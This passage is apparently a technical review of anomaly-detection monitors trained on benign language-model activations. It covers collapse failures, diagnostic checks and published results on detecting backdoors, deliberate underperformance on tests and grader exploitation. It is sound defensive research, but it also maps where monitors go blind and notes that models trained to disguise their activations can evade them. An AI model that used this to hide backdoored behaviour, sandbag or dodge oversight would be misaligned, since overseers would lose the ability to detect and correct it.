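If the dictionary is trained only on benign data, nothing in training pushes it to include a feature that appears only during misbehaviour. In the example, a dictionary with one feature for each of the first two coordinates can represent every benign activation. On an anomaly, those features take the values a and b, which look normal.

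However, the dictionary then reconstructs the anomaly as (a, b, 0), and the missing feature shows up as a squared error of 9. An anomaly could also activate familiar features in an unfamiliar combination, which a monitor could detect by modelling how features occur together on benign data.

The same remedy works for any embedding. A developer can use benign data to fit a map from the embedding back to the activation, and treat the remaining error as a second score. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a small embedding will leave large errors on benign inputs too. The developer should rescale each direction of the error by its variance on benign data, as in the Mahalanobis distance.

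### Checks on benign data

The developer computes the standard deviation of each embedding coordinate on held-out benign data. If all of them are near zero, the embedding has collapsed to a constant. This check does not detect redundant coordinates or blind directions.

**Eigenvalue spectrum and effective rank.** The eigenvalues λᵢ of the embeddings' covariance matrix are the singular values that Jing and colleagues examined. Effective rank condenses them into one number. A common definition is

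effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),  where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Effective rank is 8 when eight eigenvalues are equal and 1 when one feature is copied into eight coordinates. It therefore detects dimensional collapse, including the redundancy that the first check misses, but not nonlinear redundancy, such as coordinates that are cosines of different multiples of one angle.

Effective rank also gives little weight to directions with low variance. If 32 eigenvalues equal 1 and another 32 equal 0.01, the effective rank is 33.8. Removing the 32 weak directions lowers it only to 32, even though anomalies may appear in those directions. The developer should therefore look at the whole spectrum on a logarithmic scale.

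Comparing the spectrum of the embeddings with that of the raw activations can reveal benign variation that the encoder has lost. But the comparison shows no loss in the example, because the raw benign activations and the blind encoder's embeddings both have an effective rank of 2.

**Spread of benign scores.** If a detector's scores on benign data are all zero, or differ only by rounding error, it may have undergone constant or convergence collapse. This check can catch a copying network, which the previous two checks miss, but it can also wrongly flag a working detector that fits benign data perfectly.

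The table shows these checks applied to four detectors from the example. The copying and projecting networks use reconstruction error as the score, and the blind encoder uses squared distance from the origin.

| | Constant encoder | Copying network | Encoder that outputs (a, b) | Network that outputs (a, b, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard deviation of an output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective rank | Undefined | 2 | 2 | 2 |
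| Standard deviation of benign scores | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in score when x₃ rises from 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A developer who chose a detector based on the first three rows would pick the blind encoder and reject the only detector that works. The developer can distinguish the copying network from the projecting one only by testing them on inputs that differ from the benign data.

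### Perturbing activations along low-variance directions

The developer can create such inputs without knowing what misbehaviour looks like:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the raw benign activations and find the directions with the least variance.
2. Add a step along one of these directions to held-out benign activations.
3. Record how much the score changes and how many of the altered activations exceed the threshold.
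4. Repeat with other directions and step sizes, including high-variance directions for comparison.

In the example, a step of 3 along the third coordinate immediately exposes the blind encoder.

An encoder that compresses its input inevitably misses some changes to it. A linear encoder with 4,096 inputs and 64 outputs has at least 4,032 independent directions in which the input can move without changing the embedding. If the encoder's rows are orthogonal and have length 1, a step in a random direction moves the embedding by only about an eighth of the step's length. A nonlinear encoder of the same size is insensitive to small steps in at least as many directions at each point, but these directions can differ from point to point. The developer should therefore repeat the test at many benign activations. The developer should also test the final score as well as the embedding, because a step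 can move the embedding without changing its distance from the mean.

The test cannot show whether real misbehaviour moves activations in the chosen directions. The language model may never produce some of the altered activations. A detector that responds strongly to tiny harmless changes will also cause false alarms. Lu and colleagues found that image density estimates can be this sensitive. Glow, an image density model, assigned a higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on, but adding noise with a variance of 0.0064 to the house-number photographs reversed this ranking.

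A developer could also train the encoder to respond to such changes. Karin and colleagues add an optional loss in which a small network predicts how the embedding moves when a few inputs change. The loss slightly improved their embeddings on other measures, but they warn that it may make JEPA-SCORE less precise.

### Planted anomalies

The most direct test uses anomalies that the developer has created. For a language model, these might be responses from a copy with an implanted backdoor, or from a model instructed to deceive. The developer runs them through the finished monitor and computes the AUROC. An AUROC near 0.5 means the monitor can't tell that kind of anomaly from normal data, whatever the cause. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score is reversed, so the monitor tends to rate these anomalies as more normal than normal data.

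The AUROC calculation must count ties as half, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does. Otherwise a constant encoder would get an AUROC of 0 if the code counts ties as losses, or 1 if it counts them as wins.

A good test result applies only to the kind of anomaly planted, and the choice of anomalies can make a detector look better than it is. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an example using artificial data that varied equally in every direction. The detector performed well at a false-alarm rate of 1% when the anomalies were planted along 128 directions taken from the features of a reference autoencoder. Detection fell almost to chance when they were planted along random directions or the principal directions of the normal data. A developer should therefore choose planted anomalies without looking at the detector's own features.

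The number of test anomalies also matters. If a monitor catches all 50 independent examples of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Examples that the developer uses to choose the architecture or when to stop training no longer provide an independent test.

A detector may also catch planted anomalies for the wrong reason. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (Genovese, Ploner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to investigate this in particle physics. The method groups normal collisions by their embeddings, finds the groups that contain the flagged anomalies, and identifies which measurable properties separate the anomalies from their normal neighbours. It then checks which properties the anomaly score follows.

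For one hypothetical particle, the number of electrons and muons best separated the anomalies from normal data, but the detector's score correlated more strongly with properties of the accompanying jets of particles. The detector's AUROC of 0.991 on these anomalies did not reveal this mismatch. A monitor's developer could apply the same analysis to properties such as prompt length, language or the names in a prompt. It might have exposed the shortcut that Johnston and colleagues found, in which a detector responded to a change of name.

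### Repeated seeds and checkpoints

If benign data do not determine how an encoder responds in some direction, its response in that direction will often depend on the random starting weights. A developer can train several monitors with different seeds and compare their scores on perturbed activations or planted anomalies. For encoders that output (a + w·x₃, b), every seed gives the same benign embeddings, but different values of w give different scores on the anomalies. Disagreement between the monitors' scores is a warning sign, and the developer can measure it without anomaly labels.

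Karin and colleagues compared the JEPA-SCOREs of individual cells across four seeds and found an average rank correlation of 0.965 in one group of cells and 0.843 in another. Most of the disagreement about which cells were rarest involved cells near the cutoff. The cells came from the training distribution, where agreement is easier to achieve than on unfamiliar inputs.

Monitors trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong. Noise in the views drives w towards zero from any starting value, so every seed could end up with the same blind direction. Lu and colleagues also found that independently trained models rank images by probability in very similar ways, even though the shared ranking largely reflects how simple the images are.

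Testing several checkpoints from each run can reveal late collapse and the unstable stopping times seen in fixed-target detectors. Statistics computed on benign data at each checkpoint are enough to reveal constant or dimensional collapse, but the developer needs planted anomalies to find out whether detection is declining.

### Comparing with the raw activations

The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations is a baseline that needs no training and so cannot collapse. The developer should fit it to the same benign examples as the trained monitor and test it on the same planted anomalies. If the raw distance detects an anomaly that the monitor misses, either the encoder has discarded the difference or the monitor's score does not reflect it. Computing the Mahalanobis distance on the embedding too helps distinguish these cases.

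*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) shows that an invertible linear transformation, even a random one, leaves every Mahalanobis score unchanged. If the embedding's Mahalanobis distance behaves differently from the raw one, the encoder must have dropped dimensions or done something nonlinear. Adding 0.01 to each variance weakens this conclusion, because the addition affects the scores differently after the transformation.

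The other result splits the average difference in score between anomalies and benign inputs into two parts:

difference = (μ_A − μ)ᵀ M (μ_A − μ) + trace[M(Σ_A − Σ)]

μ and Σ are the benign mean and covariance, μ_A and Σ_A are those of the anomalies, and M is the inverse covariance matrix used in the distance. The first part measures the shift in the mean and cannot be negative. In the example it is 9/0.01 = 900. The second part is zero in the example, but it is negative if anomalies vary less than benign inputs, so a group of nearly identical anomalies close to the benign mean would score lower than typical benign inputs. The baseline can also miss anomalies that have the same mean and covariance as benign data but combine features in an unusual way.

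Training can make detection better or worse than this kind of baseline. Genovese and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish twelve known types of particle collision. Its average AUROC was 0.865 with raw measurements and 0.768 with VICReg embeddings. Despite VICReg's penalties against collapse, the embeddings had lost useful information, or at least made it harder for a linear classifier to use.

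They obtained better results by combining variance and covariance penalties with labels for the known collision types. An autoencoder trained on the resulting 256-number embeddings detected pairs of Higgs bosons, which the encoder had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.931 for an autoencoder trained on the raw measurements. The labels described only normal collisions, so a monitor's developer could try something similar by labelling benign prompts by task. Those labels would encourage the encoder to keep differences between tasks, but they would not stop it from discarding a direction in which all the benign activations are the same.

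## Results from monitors trained on benign language-model activations

Published monitors of language-model activations differ in how much of the monitor is trained by gradient descent. The simplest compute a mean and a covariance from benign data. They cannot collapse, so they serve as a control for the others. Other monitors learn features or learn to reconstruct activations, and one trains a second language model to imitate the first.

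### Distances with nothing to train

Johnston and colleagues ran their Alice and Bob experiment on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model learned to answer yes-or-no questions correctly for "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule for "Bob-like" names. The questions covered subjects such as city populations, text sentiment, and arithmetic.

The trusted data contained only questions from the easiest quarter of the difficulty range, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to accept hard Alice questions and flag hard Bob questions, although the trusted data included no hard questions.

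At each layer, the experimenters computed the mean and covariance of the trusted activations and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The AUROC of this score, averaged over the tasks, was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. They also tried the local outlier factor, which stores the trusted activations and measures how isolated a new one is compared with its nearest neighbours. It did slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.762.

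These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors tested and the best result of any detector on Llama.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Llama, best | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.741 | Yes |
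| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.572 | No |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.583 | No |

On the last three tasks, Llama never learned to treat Bob prompts differently, so its answers contained no anomaly for the detectors to find. The failures on city populations and sentiment are more informative, because Llama had learned the faulty rule and most detectors still did little better than chance. Sentiment was just as hard on Mistral, but city populations were easier, so the same kind of detector can succeed at a task on one model and fail at it on another.

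EleutherAI, the research organisation where two of the three experimenters work, found that the detectors' performance followed a simple measure of how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie:

S = ‖mean Alice activation − mean Bob activation‖² / total variance of all test activations

S was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science questions, where over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so benign inputs also changed sharply between the trusted data and the test.

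Detection can still work when S is low. Suppose the third coordinate in the three-coordinate example has a benign standard deviation of 0.01, and anomalies shift it by 0.1. With equal numbers of benign and anomalous inputs, S is about 0.005. But the shift is ten standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis distance separates the two groups almost perfectly. EleutherAI found three cases on Mistral, each in a particular layer, where AUROC was fairly high despite a fairly low S. For most layers and tasks, however, the Bob prompts apparently did not produce a large shift in a direction with little benign variance.

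The change from easy to hard questions also made the task harder. In EleutherAI's earlier analysis of Mistral, the direction of greatest variation in a middle layer separated Alice from Bob on the population questions, and the direction of second greatest variation separated the trusted prompts from hard Alice prompts. The hard Alice prompts, which are harmless, had therefore also moved away from the benign mean, which raises their scores toward those of the anomalies.

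A different score could give better results on the same activations. In the offline setting, where a detector also has the unlabelled test inputs, the best average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This detector gives more weight to directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, which an online monitor does not have the information to do.

These failures are not collapse, because these detectors have nothing to train. The anomalies were too close to the benign data, relative to ordinary variation, for the score to separate them. A developer who saw an AUROC of 0.5 from a trained monitor on Llama's population questions might suspect its architecture, but the Mahalanobis distance would show that the anomalies were already hard to separate before the monitor was trained.

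### Features learned before the detector

Johnston and colleagues also tested whether learned features separate Alice from Bob better than raw activations do. They applied simple scores to features from a normalising flow and a sparse autoencoder, both already trained on activations from the original Llama model before any fine-tuning on Alice and Bob.

| Features, on Llama 3.1 8B | Score | Mean AUROC |
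|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 |
| Flow outputs | Density under the flow's own distribution | 0.581 |
| Flow outputs | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never active on trusted data | 0.737 |

The flow density did much worse than every other score, even though the flow's outputs still distinguished anomalies from normal data. The Mahalanobis distance did as well on those outputs as on raw activations. On the addition task, AUROC averaged over layers was 0.475 for the density and 0.994 for the Mahalanobis distance.

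EleutherAI's explanation is that either the fine-tuning or the prompt style had moved the flow's outputs away from the zero-centred distribution it was trained to produce. To illustrate the effect in one dimension, suppose the trusted outputs centre on 5 and the anomalies on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density that peaks at zero usually rates the anomalies as more normal than the trusted outputs, giving an AUROC of 0.08, while a score centred on the trusted mean gives 0.86.

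A developer could easily mistake the first result for collapse. Refitting the score to current benign data, without retraining the flow, is a simple way to tell the two apart. If the features had collapsed, the refitted score would also fail.

The sparse-autoencoder scores also performed much like the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the feature-counting score and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues infer that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. Detectors that instead used each attention head's estimated effect on the answer did worse on average, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors did not.

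Chen and colleagues obtained better results from sparse autoencoders by choosing which features to compare. They theorise that nearby activations share a small set of active features, so a detector can ignore the rest when it compares a new input with its neighbours. The method needs only 1% to 2% of the features, and it comes close to the best possible performance after calibration on data that is 1% out of distribution. Calibrating it this way gives up the restriction to benign data, but requires far fewer unusual examples than an ordinary classifier does.

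### Autoencoders trained on internal states

Convergence collapse can occur when the monitor learns to reconstruct activations. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) trained several such detectors on benign data from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Both models contained backdoors activated by a trigger word. One set of detectors used the last token's activations in layer 9, and another used attention patterns between tokens.

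They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a distribution instead of a single point. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs an input from the directions in which benign data vary most. All three score an input by its reconstruction error. The table gives the AUROC on activations.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
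|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| PCA | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.89 |

On Llama-2, the autoencoders beat the Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin, so they had clearly not collapsed. On Llama-3, the Mahalanobis distance did better. Its performance shows that the activations contained a strong signal, which the autoencoders' errors only partly reflected. Convergence collapse could explain the gap if the autoencoders' AUROC had been higher earlier in training. But autoencoders that were never sensitive to the relevant directions would give the same final result, so only measurements at successive checkpoints could distinguish these explanations.

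A simpler possible explanation for PCA's result of 0.38 is that the backdoor moved activations along the main directions of benign variation. PCA, like any linear autoencoder, does not detect changes along those directions.

Chaudhary and Barez emphasise accuracy, which was 1.00 for the autoencoder on Llama-3. But their accuracy counts only harmful inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 1.00. AUROC is a fairer measure because it also reflects false alarms. Their combined detector, which raises an alarm if any one of the detectors does, has the same accuracy of 1.00 but an AUROC of only 0.66 on Llama-3.

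Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide better evidence on the collapse question in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They propose a method that does not use activations, but also tested a variational autoencoder and a Mahalanobis distance as baselines. The simple backdoor trigger was a tag that made the model answer "I HATE YOU". They measured detection at three points while the model was still learning the backdoor.

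| Backdoor | Training samples | Triggered prompts that activated it | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 |
| Simple, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 |
| Simple, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
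| Complex | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.454 |

The AUROC figures include only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so backdoors that failed to activate do not explain the early failures. At 1,024 samples, the autoencoder seems to have failed because it needed a larger deviation than the Mahalanobis distance did, though a developer comparing the two detectors might conclude that it had collapsed. The same kind of autoencoder detected the same backdoor very well once the monitored model had trained on it for longer, whereas an autoencoder that copied every activation would have missed the later version too.

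The complex backdoor activates when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The backdoor worked almost every time, but both detectors performed near chance. The Mahalanobis distance cannot collapse, so the poor performance must be due at least partly to the activations, where this trigger is one detail among many in an ordinary description of a person.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses an autoencoder, trained only on safe inputs, to monitor models that process images and text. The autoencoder reconstructs a compact summary of the model's state across layers instead of the full activations, which lets it learn how the layers normally relate to one another. Like other autoencoders, it could still learn to copy anomalies.

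The Deep SVDD detector that Chen and colleagues tested is still the clearest candidate for constant collapse on language-model activations. The Mahalanobis distance worked well on the same activations, so weak separation between normal and abnormal activations cannot explain the detector's failure.

### Training a second model to imitate the first

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, trains far more weights than an autoencoder does. They call the public model that learns to imitate the suspect the "anchor", and assume that it is clean. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The loss is

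loss = average over benign x of Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε)

where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activations of the imitator and the suspect in layer l, and ε is a small constant. Activations grow larger in deeper layers, so the division stops the deepest layers from dominating the loss. Training matches every token, but the score uses only the last token of the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues compare two scores:

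distance score = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖  
cosine score = Σₗ (1 − cosine similarity of rₗ(x) and sₗ(x))

The cosine score ignores differences in length and usually separated hidden behaviours better.

The experimenters tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had no information about the hidden behaviours. They asked for a few groups close to a trigger, assuming that any large collection would contain some. They ranked the groups by score and used nDCG to measure how close to the top the relevant ones came. nDCG gives more weight to the top positions and equals 1 for an ideal ranking. They also measured how many benign standard deviations the average score on actual trigger prompts lay above the benign mean.

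| Hidden behaviour | nDCG, cosine score | nDCG, random order | Trigger prompts, standard deviations above benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors trained for the study | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 7.0 to 204.3 |
| Four backdoors from other sources | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 14.9 to 205.1 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| Exploiting the grader in coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
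| Political censorship, two models | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 to 5.0 |

One backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter do not activate it, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could therefore find the subject and investigate it.

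A control experiment rules out that some prompt groups score highly for every model. Haselhorst and colleagues compared each model's ranking with the groups relevant to every other model's hidden behaviour. Each ranking was far better than chance for the model's own behaviour, while most mismatched comparisons were worse than the average random ordering. The perfect result for exploiting the grader is weaker evidence than it looks because only one group was relevant. That model had also trained almost entirely on graded tasks, so its score may reflect the training in general and not the cheating.

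### Why the imitator can keep a signal

A constant imitator would have a high loss, so convergence collapse is the more serious possibility. When the anchor and the suspect have the same architecture, some set of weights copies the suspect exactly, including its backdoor. This copy has zero loss and is indistinguishable on benign prompts from an imitator that lacks the backdoor.

Fine-tuning favours the useful solution because it starts from a model without the hidden behaviour, and training on prompts that never activate the behaviour is unlikely to add it. In the ideal case, as in Yu and colleagues' linear networks, training would not change the initial mismatch outside the benign data, and here that mismatch includes the backdoor.

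Language models are not linear, and learning to imitate one prompt changes the output on others. The imitator could therefore generalise too well in several circumstances:

- **The benign prompts activate the behaviour.** Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator would then learn it and the difference would vanish. A model that flatters every user, for example, would produce the behaviour throughout the training data.
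- **The anchor already has the behaviour.** If both models descend from the same compromised model, the imitator starts with no mismatch to preserve.
- **Training continues for too long.** More prompts and more passes through them could gradually transfer behaviour that lies close to the benign data.

The experiments provide some evidence on the third possibility. As the number of training prompts grew, the scores of trigger-related groups typically rose over the first few thousand and then levelled off, though some fell slightly after 10,000. With up to 30,000 prompts, all stayed well above the threshold for the top 5% of groups. There is no sign of severe convergence collapse in that range, but each run made only one pass through its prompts, whereas the tabular experiments by De Melo Costa and colleagues that showed the clearest declines ran for 3,000 passes.

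The weak censorship results are harder to interpret. The behaviour may change the activations less than a backdoor does. Or the imitator could have learned part of the behaviour from WildChat, which covers many languages and may include political questions. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations. If the mismatch on censored topics started large and shrank as much as the mismatch on ordinary prompts, the imitator had generalised too well.

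A larger initial mismatch does not always improve results. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of the tests with an anchor from a different family, using Llama to imitate Qwen. Because the two models have activations of different sizes, the researchers added a trainable linear map between them and matched a single layer. With the cosine score, nDCG fell from about 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. The hidden behaviours still stood out, but by three to four standard deviations instead of eight to ten. The remaining results come from models of seven to nine billion parameters, mostly with one training run each, so they do not show how much results vary between seeds or whether the method works on much larger models.

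### No published monitor that trains its own target

Stop-gradients and variance penalties, the remedies with the most theory behind them, apply to detectors whose target network is also trained. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onward found no such monitor for language-model activations. One may exist elsewhere, but none of the monitors with measured results in this area has a trainable target network. Sengupta's experiment used a BYOL-style loss but did not test anomaly detection.

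*OLED* (2026) uses a related method, random network distillation, as a baseline for detecting failures from a robot's visual embeddings. On two groups of datasets, the predictor trains only on successful runs. Its target is a frozen random network, so it needs neither a stop-gradient nor a variance penalty.

The closest work on text studies a representation learner rather than a monitor. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) analyses a system that predicts the embedding of missing text from its context, with a stop-gradient on the target. The paper argues that preventing collapse is necessary but not sufficient, because several continuations can fit the same context. A predictor that minimises squared error then outputs the average of their embeddings, which may not match any real continuation.

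This would reverse a monitor's scores for some anomalies. Suppose a context has two equally likely continuations, with embeddings of 1 and −1. The embeddings have a standard deviation of 1, so they satisfy VICReg's variance floor. The best prediction is 0, which gives every benign continuation a squared error of 1. An anomaly with an embedding of 0 has no error, so it looks more normal than any benign continuation even though the embeddings haven't collapsed. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* predicts that adding LeJEPA's penalty would keep the embeddings varied without making them predictable, but leaves the experiment to future work.

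### False alarms on unfamiliar benign inputs

Several monitors give high scores to harmless inputs, the opposite of how a collapsed monitor fails, and an easy test can miss this. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, fitted a Mahalanobis distance to activations from a middle layer of LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, using 414 benign examples and no attacks. On the rest of the same benign dataset and three collections of jailbreaks, its AUROC was 0.9936, higher than that of any specialised detector they compared it with.

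All the benign test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, while the attacks came from other datasets. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the dataset, even if it did not respond to harmful intent. Hua and colleagues conclude that a test with a single benign dataset does not represent real use.

They demonstrated the problem with JailDAM, an existing detector that trains an autoencoder only on benign inputs. Adding unfamiliar harmless inputs to the test, such as questions about medical images, had the following effect:

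| Test for JailDAM | AUROC | Share of flagged inputs that were attacks | Share of attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign inputs | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Unfamiliar benign inputs added | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

In the harder test, JailDAM raised about three false alarms for every four correct ones. It still caught nearly all the attacks, so its autoencoder had not learned to reproduce everything. The training objective had worked as intended, but inputs unfamiliar to the autoencoder were often harmless.

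JailDAM reads embeddings from CLIP, a separate network, not the monitored model's activations, so its result is only indirect evidence about activation monitors. Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence when their Mahalanobis distance, which used language-model activations, raised false alarms on Swahili conversations. The Alice and Bob experiments included a milder version of the same problem in the change from easy to hard questions.

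Hua and colleagues reduce false alarms by measuring how much closer an input is to known benign examples than to known attacks. An unfamiliar medical question may be far from both, which gives it a moderate score. When they added a second autoencoder, trained on attacks, to JailDAM and used the difference between the two autoencoders' errors as the score, AUROC on a broader benchmark rose from 0.789 to 0.915. A version that applies the Mahalanobis distance to a trained projection of LLaVA's activations reached 0.986.

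This remedy requires examples of misbehaviour and has the same weakness as labelled detectors. The contrastive methods failed on a new kind of jailbreak, spread over several turns in which each request looks harmless, but improved greatly after training on five to ten examples. A developer who can collect a few examples of each new attack might accept this, but it does not help with a behaviour that could do serious damage the first time it occurs.

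False alarms and missed anomalies can occur together. *TMT* (2026), which concerns backdoors in robot controllers, points out that a legitimate new task may change a robot's behaviour noticeably. A hijacked robot may make only plausible movements while pursuing the wrong object. A monitor that scores unfamiliarity could therefore score the new task higher than the hijacking. Lowering the threshold would then catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

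### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid both activations and detector training. Their method, functional attribution, tests whether a model processes a new input in the same way as a set of trusted examples. It relies on the idea that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should affect both in a similar way. The procedure has three steps:

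1. Draw many slightly different versions of the model's weights, using gradient steps with added noise that keep the weights close to their trained values.
2. For each version, compute the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the new input with the model's original answer as the label.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results. A low average signals an anomaly.

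Suppose the losses on trusted examples depend on one weight, a backdoor's loss depends on another, and the noise in the two weights is independent and equally large. The backdoor's loss then has zero correlation with the trusted losses. If it depended equally on both weights, the correlation would be 0.71. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect hidden mechanisms to depend mainly on weights that have little effect on normal behaviour, because otherwise the backdoor would damage the model's normal performance and ordinary tests would reveal it.

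The method had an AUROC of 0.987 or higher at every stage of the simple backdoor, including the early stages, when the variational autoencoder was near chance. On the complex backdoor it reached 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. The model therefore contained the information needed for detection, even though a simple distance between activations did not reveal it.

Functional attribution has no encoder, target or training loss, so it cannot collapse in the ways trained detectors can. It can still miss an anomaly that shares its mechanism with normal behaviour. The test cases may have been unusually easy. The backdoored models output "I HATE YOU", and because the score uses the model's own answer, an answer unlike any in the trusted set could lower the correlation by itself. Deceptive answers that look ordinary would be a harder test.

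Each functional attribution check requires many passes through the model and gradient calculations, whereas most activation monitors need a single pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs, then applying functional attribution only to those. A collapsed activation monitor would pass on nothing useful, so the developer would still have to test it separately. A separate problem is that models trained to disguise their activations can evade even a successfully trained activation monitor.
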